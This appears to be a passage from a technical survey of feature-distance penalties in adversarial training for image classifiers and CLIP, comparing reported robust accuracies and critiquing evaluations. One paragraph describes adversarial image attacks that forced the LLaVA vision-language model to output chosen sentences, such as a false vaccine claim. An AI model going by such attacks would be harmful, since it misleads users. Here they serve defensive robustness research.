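To make features match, researchers usually add a feature penalty to the training loss. The general form is

Loss = L(θ, x′, y) + λ · D(h(x), h(x′))

Here L is the classification loss on the adversarial input, D is the distance between the two sets of features, and λ is a weight that the developer sets. With λ = 0, this is plain adversarial training. Some methods compute the classification loss on both inputs, or on the natural input alone. Methods differ mainly in what D compares and in which parts of the network the penalty can change.

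### One training step

Liu and JaJa use this loss with the Euclidean distance between features just before the final layer. For each batch of images, their training program goes through five operations:

1. Take natural images x and their correct labels y.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD against the current network to get x′. On CIFAR-10, Liu and JaJa take five steps of 2/255 within the usual limit of 8/255.
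3. Run x and x′ through the network and record both sets of features.
4. Compute the classification loss from the logits of x′, then add λ times the feature distance.
5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to the weights, and update them.

The penalty adds little computing time because the attack already takes up most of the training time. A ten-step attack needs ten forward and backward passes through the network, and the update needs one more. Including the natural images raises the total from 11 passes to about 12.

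The attack in operation 2 targets the classification loss rather than the feature distance, so x′ need not be the allowed input with the largest feature distance. Sabour and colleagues found that attacking features directly disturbs the middle layers much more than attacking the output does. Training with a penalty at a middle layer may therefore never include the changes that move that layer's features most, which weakens premise 3.

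A feature penalty would be more limited if its adversarial images came from a one-step attack of fixed size, because it would compare features only at that size. Teymourian and colleagues tested a network trained on one-step changes of a fixed size against one-step changes of other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to handle changes close to the training size, but not smaller ones in the same direction.

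### What the penalty can add

Liu and JaJa justify the penalty by arguing that adversarial training only puts the natural and adversarial images on the correct side of the boundary. This is slightly too simple, because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, although it soon has little further to fall. With two classes and a lead of 5, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007. Suppose the natural image has a lead of 12 and its adversarial version has a lead of 5. The classification loss is close to zero for both, yet the attack has removed more than half of the lead. A feature penalty still responds to that difference, and reducing it leaves less for a stronger attack to build on.

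The penalty also gives more detailed guidance than a label, because the natural input's features provide a target for every activation in the layer, while a label gives only the correct class.

However, the network can reduce the distance in unhelpful ways. If it halves all its features, the distance between x and x′ halves, but so do the distances between classes. The classification loss counteracts this shrinkage, and the balance depends on λ.

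### Which features move

The same weights produce h(x) and h(x′), so an update can bring them together by moving either one. Na and colleagues compared two versions of the penalty. Their bidirectional loss, ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖², moves both. Their pivot loss has the same value but applies a stop-gradient to h(x), which treats the natural features as constants in the gradient computation. If a natural feature is 4 and its adversarial version is 1, the bidirectional loss pulls both towards 2.5, while the pivot loss pulls only the 1 towards 4. The rationale for the pivot loss is that the natural features are better and should serve as the target. These can still drift, because any change to the weights affects both h(x) and h(x′).

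The choice between the bidirectional and pivot losses made little difference. Na and colleagues trained on one-step adversarial images and tested on iterative attacks. On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3, accuracy was 60.2% without a penalty, 88.5% with the bidirectional loss and 88.9% with the pivot loss.

The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. For a 110-layer network, the pivot loss penalty raised accuracy from 9.2% to 20.9% under an iterative attack with a limit of 4/255, and natural accuracy stayed at 92.3%. Without the penalty, the network also classified 95.2% of one-step adversarial images at 16/255 correctly. This was higher than its accuracy on natural images, a typical sign of catastrophic overfitting. The penalty reduced this problem but did not remove it. Na and colleagues then also trained on iterative adversarial images made against another defended network, which raised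 accuracy at 4/255 to 33.4% without the penalty and 42.5% with it.

These figures date from 2017. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the defence in 2018, its accuracy fell to 15% at a limit of about 4/255.

Na and colleagues also found that the pivot loss made the features smaller overall. Giving the loss a higher weight improved accuracy under iterative attacks but lowered natural accuracy, and training diverged at weights above 0.3. They suggest that features from different classes overlap once they shrink far enough. They also tried penalising earlier layers, but penalising the layer just before the softmax worked best.

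### Training a denoiser instead of the classifier

Liao and colleagues avoid shrinkage by leaving the classifier alone. They put a denoising network D in front of it and train only D, with the loss

‖h(D(x′)) − h(x)‖

where ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values. The classifier's weights are frozen, so the natural features cannot move and D cannot reduce the distance by rescaling the layer. The tail also stays the same, so its sensitivity cannot increase during training to offset the smaller distance.

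The ImageNet experiments used three training signals: the features of the last convolutional layer, the logits, and the ordinary classification loss. The first two need no labels. The table gives accuracy on natural images and on adversarial images with perturbations of up to 16/255, made by attacking Inception v3 alone or together with other networks. The baseline is a network trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial images from several other networks.

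| Defence | Natural images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% |
| Denoiser, pixel distance | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| Denoiser, feature distance | 76.1% | 67.4% |
| Denoiser, logit distance | 76.2% | 69.2% |
| Denoiser, classification loss | 74.9% | 73.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing features instead of pixels. The denoiser also worked on classes and models it wasn't trained on. When Liao and colleagues trained it on 750 classes and tested it on 250 others, it raised accuracy at 16/255 from 15.3% to 65.7%. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained with the ResNet itself (71.7% and 72.9%). Their entry beat 106 other teams to win a 2017 competition on adversarial defences.

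Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their attacks were "oblivious", meaning that the attacker computed gradients through the classifier alone, without the denoiser. The results show that the denoiser can undo changes aimed at the bare classifier. They don't measure robust accuracy for the denoiser and classifier combined, which an attacker could treat as one network.

Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a similar denoiser to match features at three layers of a separate frozen network, VGG-16. Although the training loss compared more layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under PGD was 38.5%, against 42.2% for the method of Liao and colleagues. The attacker again did not know about the defence.

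### From the last layer to the output

Liu and JaJa return to training the classifier itself and penalise divergence in the last layer's features. Their 2018 results predate AutoAttack, but they tested whether the gain survived longer attacks. The penalty raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points under a five-step PGD attack, the kind used in training, and by about 5 points under a 200-step attack (38.64% to 43.70%). Under a 20-step attack, the gain was 4.5 points, but only 2.8 in a network three times as wide. Against adversarial images transferred from an independently trained copy of the network, the penalty added 1.7 points when the PGD attack took five steps, but nothing when it took 20 or more.

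TRADES moves the comparison one step further, to the output probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive it by splitting the robust error, which is the share of inputs that are wrong already or that some allowed change can make wrong:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within the attack limit of a class boundary. The split between natural and boundary error matches the distinction between correctness and agreement, because natural error violates premise 4, while boundary error means that an attack can change the class.

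Accuracy on natural inputs can conflict with agreement between natural and adversarial inputs. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, divided into strips of width ε whose correct class alternates. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker who can move a point by ε can always push it into a strip of the other class. A classifier that gives every point the same class has perfect agreement, but it is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

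The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how far one list of probabilities, p, is from another, q. It is zero only when the lists are identical.

The classification loss now uses the natural image, so the label no longer acts directly on the adversarial image. The attack now maximises the penalty, so the model trains on the changes that cause the most disagreement the attack can find. PGD starts from x plus a little random noise, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x. The penalty does not use labels, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled images.

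The weight β controls the balance between natural and robust accuracy. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% and reduced natural accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. Between weights of 1 and 5, natural accuracy fell by almost one percentage point for each point gained in robust accuracy.

TRADES compares outputs and does not require similar features at any hidden layer. It therefore hardly needs premise 2 and relies almost entirely on training to secure the agreement. Adversarial logit pairing, which compares logits, is closely related.

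### Relations between images and angles

A penalty can also compare how images relate to each other. Liu and colleagues use the two matrices of cosine similarities described earlier, M(X) for a batch of natural images and M(X′) for their adversarial versions. Their penalty is

(1/B²) Σᵢⱼ exp(|Mᵢⱼ(X′) − Mᵢⱼ(X)|)

where B is the number of images in the batch. The exponential makes large gaps count for more: the slope of the penalty is 1 when there is no gap and about 2.7 when the gap is 1. Before computing the similarities, the program averages each feature map over the image and scales each feature vector to length 1, so shrinking all the features brings no benefit.

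These matrices would not change if an attack swapped the features of two whole classes. The classification loss on adversarial images guards against this, so the method needs both this loss and the penalty. Liu and colleagues add the penalty to existing methods. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.39% to 23.65% with standard adversarial training and from 23.10% to 24.55% with TRADES.

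MOREL, from Hotegni and Peitz, compares angles in its extra layer. Its representation loss is

1 − (average cosine similarity of each natural–adversarial pair) + α · (contrastive loss)

The training program combines the representation loss with an established robust loss such as TRADES, using weights of about 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The experiments set α to 0.00001, so the contrastive part has very little influence. Removing it, along with the attention module that feeds it, lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 50.18% to 50.03%.

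Hotegni and Peitz report that the penalty brought the features close together. In MOREL's training space, the average cosine similarity between training images and their adversarial versions was above 0.997 for every variant. Yet the most robust ResNet-18 variant classified only about 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under PGD. The comparison is imperfect because the similarity was measured on training images, in a space that MOREL discards before testing. Part of the method's AutoAttack evaluation is unreliable, since one table lists about 70% accuracy for CIFAR-10, well above the accuracy under plain PGD, and another lists about 45%.

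### Matching a frozen reference network

The natural features also change during most of this training, and natural accuracy often falls. One remedy is to take the target from a separate, frozen network. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023) introduces ARREST, which fine-tunes an ordinarily trained classifier on adversarial images. A constraint, usually on the second-to-last layer, keeps the new network's features from drifting too far from the original's. Compared with standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ARREST has higher natural accuracy (86.63% against 82.78%) but slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack (46.14% against 47.63%). The frozen target seems to preserve natural accuracy more than it adds robustness.

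Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, apply the idea to CLIP's image encoder φ, which turns a picture into a vector. CLIP's text encoder ψ turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. To classify a picture without further training ("zero-shot"), CLIP compares its vector with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog", and chooses the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. Their method, FARE, fine-tunes a copy of the encoder with the loss

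max over x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original, frozen encoder. FARE is the purest feature penalty in this group, because it has no classification loss and no labels. The attack maximises the feature distance itself. The unaltered picture is one of the allowed choices for x′, so a low loss also keeps φ(x) close to φ₀(x). If the maximum distance for a picture is d, then φ(x) and φ(x′) are both within d of φ₀(x), and so at most 2d apart.

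Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound on how much a change in the picture's vector can affect classification. For any phrase t,

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t))| ≤ 2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

They state it for one picture under two encoders, and it also holds with the length of φ(x) in the denominator. The argument works for any two vectors, so φ(x′) can take the place of φ(x). It then becomes a version of the margin guarantee. Let m be the gap between the two highest cosine similarities under the original encoder. A change of size d can lower the top similarity by 2d/‖φ₀(x)‖ and raise a rival by the same amount. The class therefore stays the same whenever

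d < m · ‖φ₀(x)‖ / 4

For example, with a vector of length 20 and a gap of 0.05, the adversarial vector can lie anywhere within 0.25 of the original one. It keeps the class the original CLIP assigns, even if that class is wrong, so premise 4 depends entirely on the original encoder.

The main comparison is with TeCoA, which fine-tunes the same encoder by adversarial training on ImageNet labels, while FARE uses the same images without the labels. The table shows versions trained at 4/255. The attack uses two of AutoAttack's four parts, so full AutoAttack could give lower figures.

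| Image encoder | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, natural | 13 other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

Labels help on the dataset they come from, where TeCoA is 11 points more accurate than FARE under attack. On the other datasets, FARE is equally robust and keeps more of CLIP's natural accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues explain that TeCoA adapts the encoder to ImageNet's class names, which can distort its responses to others. TeCoA's loss also depends only on angles, so the lengths of the vectors can change freely, which matters for systems that use the vectors directly. But FARE still loses nearly half of its correct answers on the other datasets under attacks at the limit used in training, so a low average penalty on training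 images did not secure the classification of new ones.

LLaVA, a vision-language model, passes CLIP's features to a language model, which is far larger than a final linear layer. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced its encoder with the FARE version and retrained nothing else. They then tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, such as a false claim about vaccines, using 10,000 attack steps at 4/255. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with FARE. FARE's closer feature match gave only partial protection against attacks that just tried to make the answers worse. These attacks lowered LLaVA's average score on captioning and question answering from 65.0 to 26.3 with FARE, and from 76.2 to 1.0 with the original encoder.

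*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits FARE with avoiding TeCoA's overfitting, but brings text back into training. It proposes text-guided fine-tuning of CLIP and reports better zero-shot robustness.

### The size of the gains on CIFAR-10

The next table compares each method with its matching baseline on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8/255. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. "PGD" refers to a PGD attack with 20 steps.

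| Method | Baseline | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer distance (2018) | Adversarial training | 80.79% → 79.52% | PGD: 39.72% → 44.25% |
| TRADES (2019) | Adversarial training | 87.30% → 84.92% | PGD: 47.04% → 56.61% |
| TRADES, repeated in 2023 | Adversarial training | 83.30% → 81.86% | AutoAttack: 46.77% → 48.30% |
| Relation consistency (2023) | Adversarial training | 83.30% → 82.44% | AutoAttack: 46.77% → 47.55% |
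| Relation consistency (2023) | TRADES | 81.86% → 82.43% | AutoAttack: 48.30% → 49.39% |
| MOREL (2024) | TRADES | 79.00% → 79.96% | PGD: 49.94% → 50.64% |
| MOREL (2024) | MART | 77.94% → 78.56% | PGD: 51.63% → 52.08% |

The recent gains are around one point. The gain from TRADES shrank from 9.6 points in 2019 to 1.5 when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison. The way researchers train and select the baseline explains more of this drop than AutoAttack does, since the two original networks still differed by 9 points under AutoAttack (53.08% and 44.04%). Robust accuracy often peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, standard adversarial training fell from 46.77% at its best to 44.11% at the end, while TRADES only fell from 48.30% to 48.24%. Much of the benefit of TRADES in that experiment therefore came from preventing a late decline,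 which a developer can also avoid by stopping training earlier.

Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, target the separation between classes instead of the distance between an image and its adversarial version. For each image, their program finds the most similar vector z* from another class in the batch. It then replaces the image's own vector z with

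z − λ · (⟨z, z*⟩ / ‖z‖²) · z

where ⟨z, z*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Added to MART, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.49% to 49.14% in a ResNet-18, but only from 51.10% to 51.33% in a larger network.

The explanation for this gain is doubtful. Singh and colleagues describe the step as removing the part of z that points towards the other class, but the formula subtracts a multiple of z itself, which only rescales the vector. With their λ of 0.001, the change is usually tiny. In their analysis, they apply the step to the logits and conclude that it lowers the final layer's Lipschitz constant. But rescaling the logits lowers the margin by the same factor, so the protected radius m/L stays the same.

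Network size has a larger effect than most of these penalties. In the comparison by Singh and colleagues, TRADES reaches 49.37% accuracy under AutoAttack in a ResNet-18 and 52.94% in the larger network. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 review of RobustBench reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, more than 20 points above any AutoAttack result in the table.

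## Why a small feature divergence can go with weak robustness

Training with a feature penalty usually lowers the penalty, but the network may gain little or no robustness. Premise 3 requires the features to stay similar under attacks that did not occur in training, and it fails if they match only on the adversarial images that the training attack finds. A match also doesn't help if the network has stopped giving different classes different features.

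### The penalty covers only the attacks used in training

The altered image x′ that the training attack finds need not be the one that moves the features most:

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ max over allowed δ of ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖

Training lowers the feature divergence on the adversarial inputs that the attack finds, but robustness depends on the largest divergence that any allowed change can cause. A network can lower the first quantity by keeping its features stable under every allowed change, or by making the damaging changes hard for the attack to find, which is gradient masking.

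Suppose an attacker may change a single pixel by up to 8. The classification loss rises to 0.5 at a change of 2, falls, then climbs to 3 at a change of 7. An attack that starts near zero and follows the slope in small steps stays around 2, where the network still gives the correct class a probability of 61%. A change of 7 would have succeeded, because with ten classes any loss above ln 10, or about 2.3, guarantees a misclassification. A penalty computed at a change of 2 does not measure what happens at 7.

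### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known case is a penalty on logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks with the loss

J + λ · (average of D(z(x), z(x′)))

where J is the classification loss on natural and adversarial images together, z(x) is the list of logits for x, and D is an L² (Euclidean) loss. Their argument was that ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to label an altered cat "cat", but gives it no signal that the altered picture resembles one particular cat picture. Because the method compares logits, its success depends nearly entirely on premise 3.

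Kannan and colleagues reported that logit pairing raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 3.9% to 27.9%, with perturbations limited to 16/255. Each attack targeted a particular wrong class and took at most ten steps. They suggested pairing intermediate features as a next step.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. With their own PGD attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model assigned 98.6% of images to the wrong class the attacker had chosen. When the attacker could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

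Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but it does not directly disprove the 27.9% figure, which remains unconfirmed.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images. Logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss near the original image. Attacks needed more steps but succeeded about as often as on an undefended network. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the training method could explain this weakness. In the version they analysed, the classification loss used only natural images. The training attacks were also aimed at chosen classes, so the network never trained on the most damaging change overall.

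### Which variants kept some robustness

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested a wider range of models, including some trained with two methods from Kannan and colleagues that take less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen natural images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither uses adversarial images in training.

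The table gives accuracy under a default PGD attack, then under the strongest PGD attack tested. The default attack takes 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets, from one starting point. The strongest takes 200 steps from each of 10,000 starting points on MNIST, and 400 steps from each of 100 starting points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The perturbation limits are 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other datasets. "Half" and "full" refer to the share of adversarial images in the classification loss.

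| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, natural images in the classification loss | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Half adversarial | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| Half adversarial, with logit pairing | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
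| Full adversarial | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| Full adversarial, with logit pairing | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing mostly masked gradients. On MNIST, their loss surfaces had many small peaks, and for some images only a few of the attack's 10,000 starting points led to a misclassification.

Adversarial logit pairing did better. It matched adversarial training on MNIST and slightly beat it on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial images in the classification loss, so a penalty on outputs can produce robustness by itself on small images. The same method failed on Tiny ImageNet. The accuracy under attack of a model that Kannan and colleagues fine-tuned and released for that dataset also fell, from 31.8% to 3.6%.

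Pairing helped most when half of the images in the classification loss were adversarial, adding between 1.7 and 4.1 points of accuracy. When all of the images were adversarial, it added 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little. Mosbach and colleagues could not rule out that some of the remaining gain also came from a distorted loss surface.

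### Gradient masking in TRADES

TRADES has a better record than logit pairing, but it can still mask gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings except for the random seed. The table compares two of these networks.

| Network | Natural images | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
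|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who chose between the two networks by their natural accuracy and their accuracy under PGD would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust. Square Attack reveals this weakness because it doesn't need gradients. It has less information about the network than PGD does, so it should not normally do better.

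Li and colleagues counted a network as unstable if its PGD accuracy was at least 8 points above its Square Attack accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with batches of 256 images, all 10 training runs were unstable at a penalty weight β of 1, 7 of 10 at β = 3, and none at β = 6. A stronger penalty therefore reduced masking here. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at the higher weights.

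In the unstable runs, accuracy on adversarial training images sometimes rose above accuracy on natural ones, which was a warning sign during training. Li and colleagues propose monitoring whether the attack has converged and, if it hasn't, adding random noise to the first ten batches of the next training pass. This raised the average AutoAttack accuracy of the unstable runs from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as that of the regular runs.

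### When features stop separating the classes

Even if the features match under every possible attack, the classifications may be wrong. In the extreme case mentioned earlier, where a network gives every image the same features, the divergence is zero and every image gets the same class. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have equal numbers of test images, accuracy is 10% with or without an attack. Premises 1 to 3 hold perfectly, but premise 4 fails on nine images in ten.

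Chen and He (2020) produced this limiting case in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. They trained a network without labels to give similar features to two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each ImageNet photograph. They used no adversarial images, but their training term was of the same kind as a feature penalty. With nothing to counteract this term, the loss quickly reached its minimum and the features became constant. A linear classifier trained on them had 0.1% accuracy, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

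Applying a stop-gradient to one version's features and adding a small predictor network raised the score to 67.7%, but neither worked without the other. Chen and He explain that a stop-gradient alone fails when the loss treats both versions symmetrically, because one term moves the first version towards the second, the other does the reverse, and together they push the weights in the same direction as the original loss.

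A classification loss usually prevents a full collapse of the features, but a partial collapse can still make feature similarity a misleading measure of robustness. Suppose the features of two classes point in directions 90 degrees apart, with the boundary halfway between them. An attack that turns a typical image's features by 20 degrees doesn't change the predicted class, and the cosine similarity between the original and attacked features is 0.94. If training brings the two classes' features within 4 degrees of each other, a turn of only 3 degrees can cross the boundary, even though the cosine similarity is 0.9986.

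In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) found signs of this in CIFAR-10 networks. They first added a plain penalty on the cosine distance between natural and adversarial features to classification losses on both kinds of image. The average cosine similarity was 0.9985, the highest of any method they measured. But when they projected the features of 2,000 natural test images onto a plane, the classes were less separated than with their improved method.

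This kind of projection can distort distances, so it is weak evidence on its own. The collapse was also far from complete, since the network correctly classified 82.93% of natural images and 46.50% under AutoAttack.

### Conflicting gradients

Waseda and colleagues looked for the cause in the training gradients. The classification losses and the penalty each produce a gradient for every parameter. If the two point in opposite directions, a step that lowers one loss tends to raise the other. With the plain penalty, the gradients conflicted for over 40% of the network's parameters.

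To find out which part of the penalty was responsible, they split it in two:

D(z′, z) = ½ · D(z′, sg(z)) + ½ · D(sg(z′), z)

Here z and z′ are the natural and adversarial features, and sg marks a stop-gradient. The first term, like the pivot loss of Na and colleagues, moves the adversarial features towards the natural ones, and the second does the reverse. In a single linear layer with weights W, an attack δ changes the features from Wᵀx to Wᵀx + Wᵀδ. The first term therefore shrinks the attacker's contribution, Wᵀδ, while the second moves the natural features in the direction of Wᵀδ. When Waseda and colleagues trained with each term separately, the second caused strong conflict and the first caused little.

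They therefore kept only the first term. They also gave natural and adversarial images separate copies of the batch normalisation layers during training, with all other weights shared. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its last column shows the average cosine similarity between the two gradients.

| Stop-gradient | Separate normalisation | Natural images | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
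|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Yes | No | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| No | Yes | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Yes | Yes | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

The stop-gradient alone removed most of the conflict but slightly lowered both accuracies. Waseda and colleagues explain that dropping half the penalty let natural and adversarial features become less alike, which made shared normalisation statistics less suitable for either. This fits the earlier finding by Na and colleagues that stopping the gradient made little difference. Gradient conflict can't be the whole explanation, because the network with the least conflict was the least robust of the four.

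The last addition was a predictor, a small two-layer network p trained to reconstruct the natural features z from the adversarial features z′. The penalty then compares p(z′) with z, so the adversarial features can vary during training without forcing large changes in the classifier. The predictor raised natural accuracy from 85.51% to 87.23% and left robust accuracy at 49.30%.

With a predictor, a low penalty no longer means that the features match, because the predictor can correct a difference between z′ and z, while the tail receives the uncorrected z′. The improved method works better than the plain penalty, even though it relies less on the original intuition.

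### Separate normalisation layers

Separate normalisation comes from *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), which treats natural and adversarial images as coming from two different distributions. Whether an image is natural or adversarial is unknown at test time, so Waseda and colleagues send every image through the layers trained on adversarial images.

Switching to the normalisation layers trained on natural images, with all other weights unchanged, raised natural accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84% but cut accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.13% to 1.98%. Two networks can therefore share every convolutional filter and still differ greatly in robustness. The natural features that the penalty uses as a target also come from normalisation layers that the finished network never uses, so a small distance in training doesn't guarantee a small distance at test time between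 the features of a natural image and those of its adversarial counterpart.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the two-distribution explanation in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on natural and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, giving each type of image its own batch normalization statistics (μ and σ) or its own learned scale and shift (γ and β), but not both. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack when the network uses the set for adversarial images.

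| Separate for natural and adversarial images | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Statistics only | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Scale and shift only | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Both | 46.19% | 23.14% |

Separate scales and shifts gave nearly all of the benefit at both limits. The statistics differed little between natural and adversarial images once the scale and shift were the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and needs a few separate parameters for each.

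Their network with fully shared normalisation was also tested with an attack that was too weak. At 8/255, it scored 49.75% under 10-step PGD, close to the 51.33% of the network with separate layers, but only 7.03% under AutoAttack.

Adding a penalty on the difference between natural and adversarial outputs largely solved this problem. At 16/255, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 0.48% to 23.60% with all normalisation still shared, though natural accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%. So such a penalty does not always cause masking, and here it appears to have removed a weakness that mixed training had created.

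### Cosine similarity does not rank defences

Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between natural and adversarial features just before the final layer for several defences, including TRADES, MART and LBGAT. LBGAT trains a network's outputs on adversarial images to match a separate teacher network's outputs on natural ones. Their own complete method, AR-AT, applies the penalty to several layers. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

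| Training | Cosine similarity | Natural images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 0.9985 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| TRADES | 0.9693 | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| Adversarial training | 0.9423 | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| MART | 0.9390 | 82.15% | 47.83% |
| LBGAT | 0.9236 | 85.00% | 48.85% |

LBGAT has the lowest similarity but the second-highest robust accuracy. Its average similarity corresponds to an angle of about 22.5 degrees, compared with 14 for TRADES and 3 for the plain penalty. Its robust accuracy is still slightly higher than that of TRADES and 2.35 points higher than that of the plain penalty. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between similarity and robust accuracy is −0.2, which is effectively no relation in so small a sample.

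The network trained with the plain penalty was still about 4 points more robust than the adversarially trained one. It also trained on natural images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, but it is evidence against very high similarity being harmful in itself.

A stronger penalty on feature divergence doesn't reliably help. When Waseda and colleagues raised its weight from 30 to 120 in a ResNet-18, natural accuracy fell from 87.93% to 86.46%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 50.15%. A larger network, WideResNet-34-10, did best with a weight of 100.

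Regularising late layers worked best. The next table shows natural accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD, for several choices of layer on CIFAR-10. A stage is a group of layers that work at the same image resolution, divided into several blocks.

| Layers in the penalty | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer before the classifier only | 86.28% / 51.78% | 88.87% / 52.50% |
| Ends of the last two stages | 87.35% / 52.27% | 88.95% / 50.74% |
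| Every block in the last stage | 87.16% / 52.27% | 89.50% / 51.76% |
| Every ReLU output in the last stage | 87.93% / 52.13% | 90.81% / 52.72% |

Waseda and colleagues recommend using every ReLU output in the last stage, though the differences in robustness are small. They found no general rule for choosing layers in new architectures. Transformers use a different kind of normalisation, so the method may not apply to them directly.

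Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Alignment* that a robust network needs stable predictions, not stable features, and that its features should change with the input as long as the class stays the same. In their ideal network, an attacker who makes half of a change to the input moves the features at every layer half as far as the full change would. This condition doesn't limit how far the features can move.

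As evidence, they picked out training images whose classification an attack could flip with a change of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Training on smaller changes to these images improved natural accuracy and hardly affected robustness. This result concerns how strongly to perturb images near a boundary, so it supports their view of features only indirectly. Their view is consistent with the margin guarantee, under which a large feature change is harmless unless it crosses a boundary.

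### Checks for an evaluator

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used checklist by Carlini and others, which calls for attacks adapted to the defence, a diverse set of attacks, and proof that the attacks have converged. For a feature penalty, these requirements lead to the following checks.

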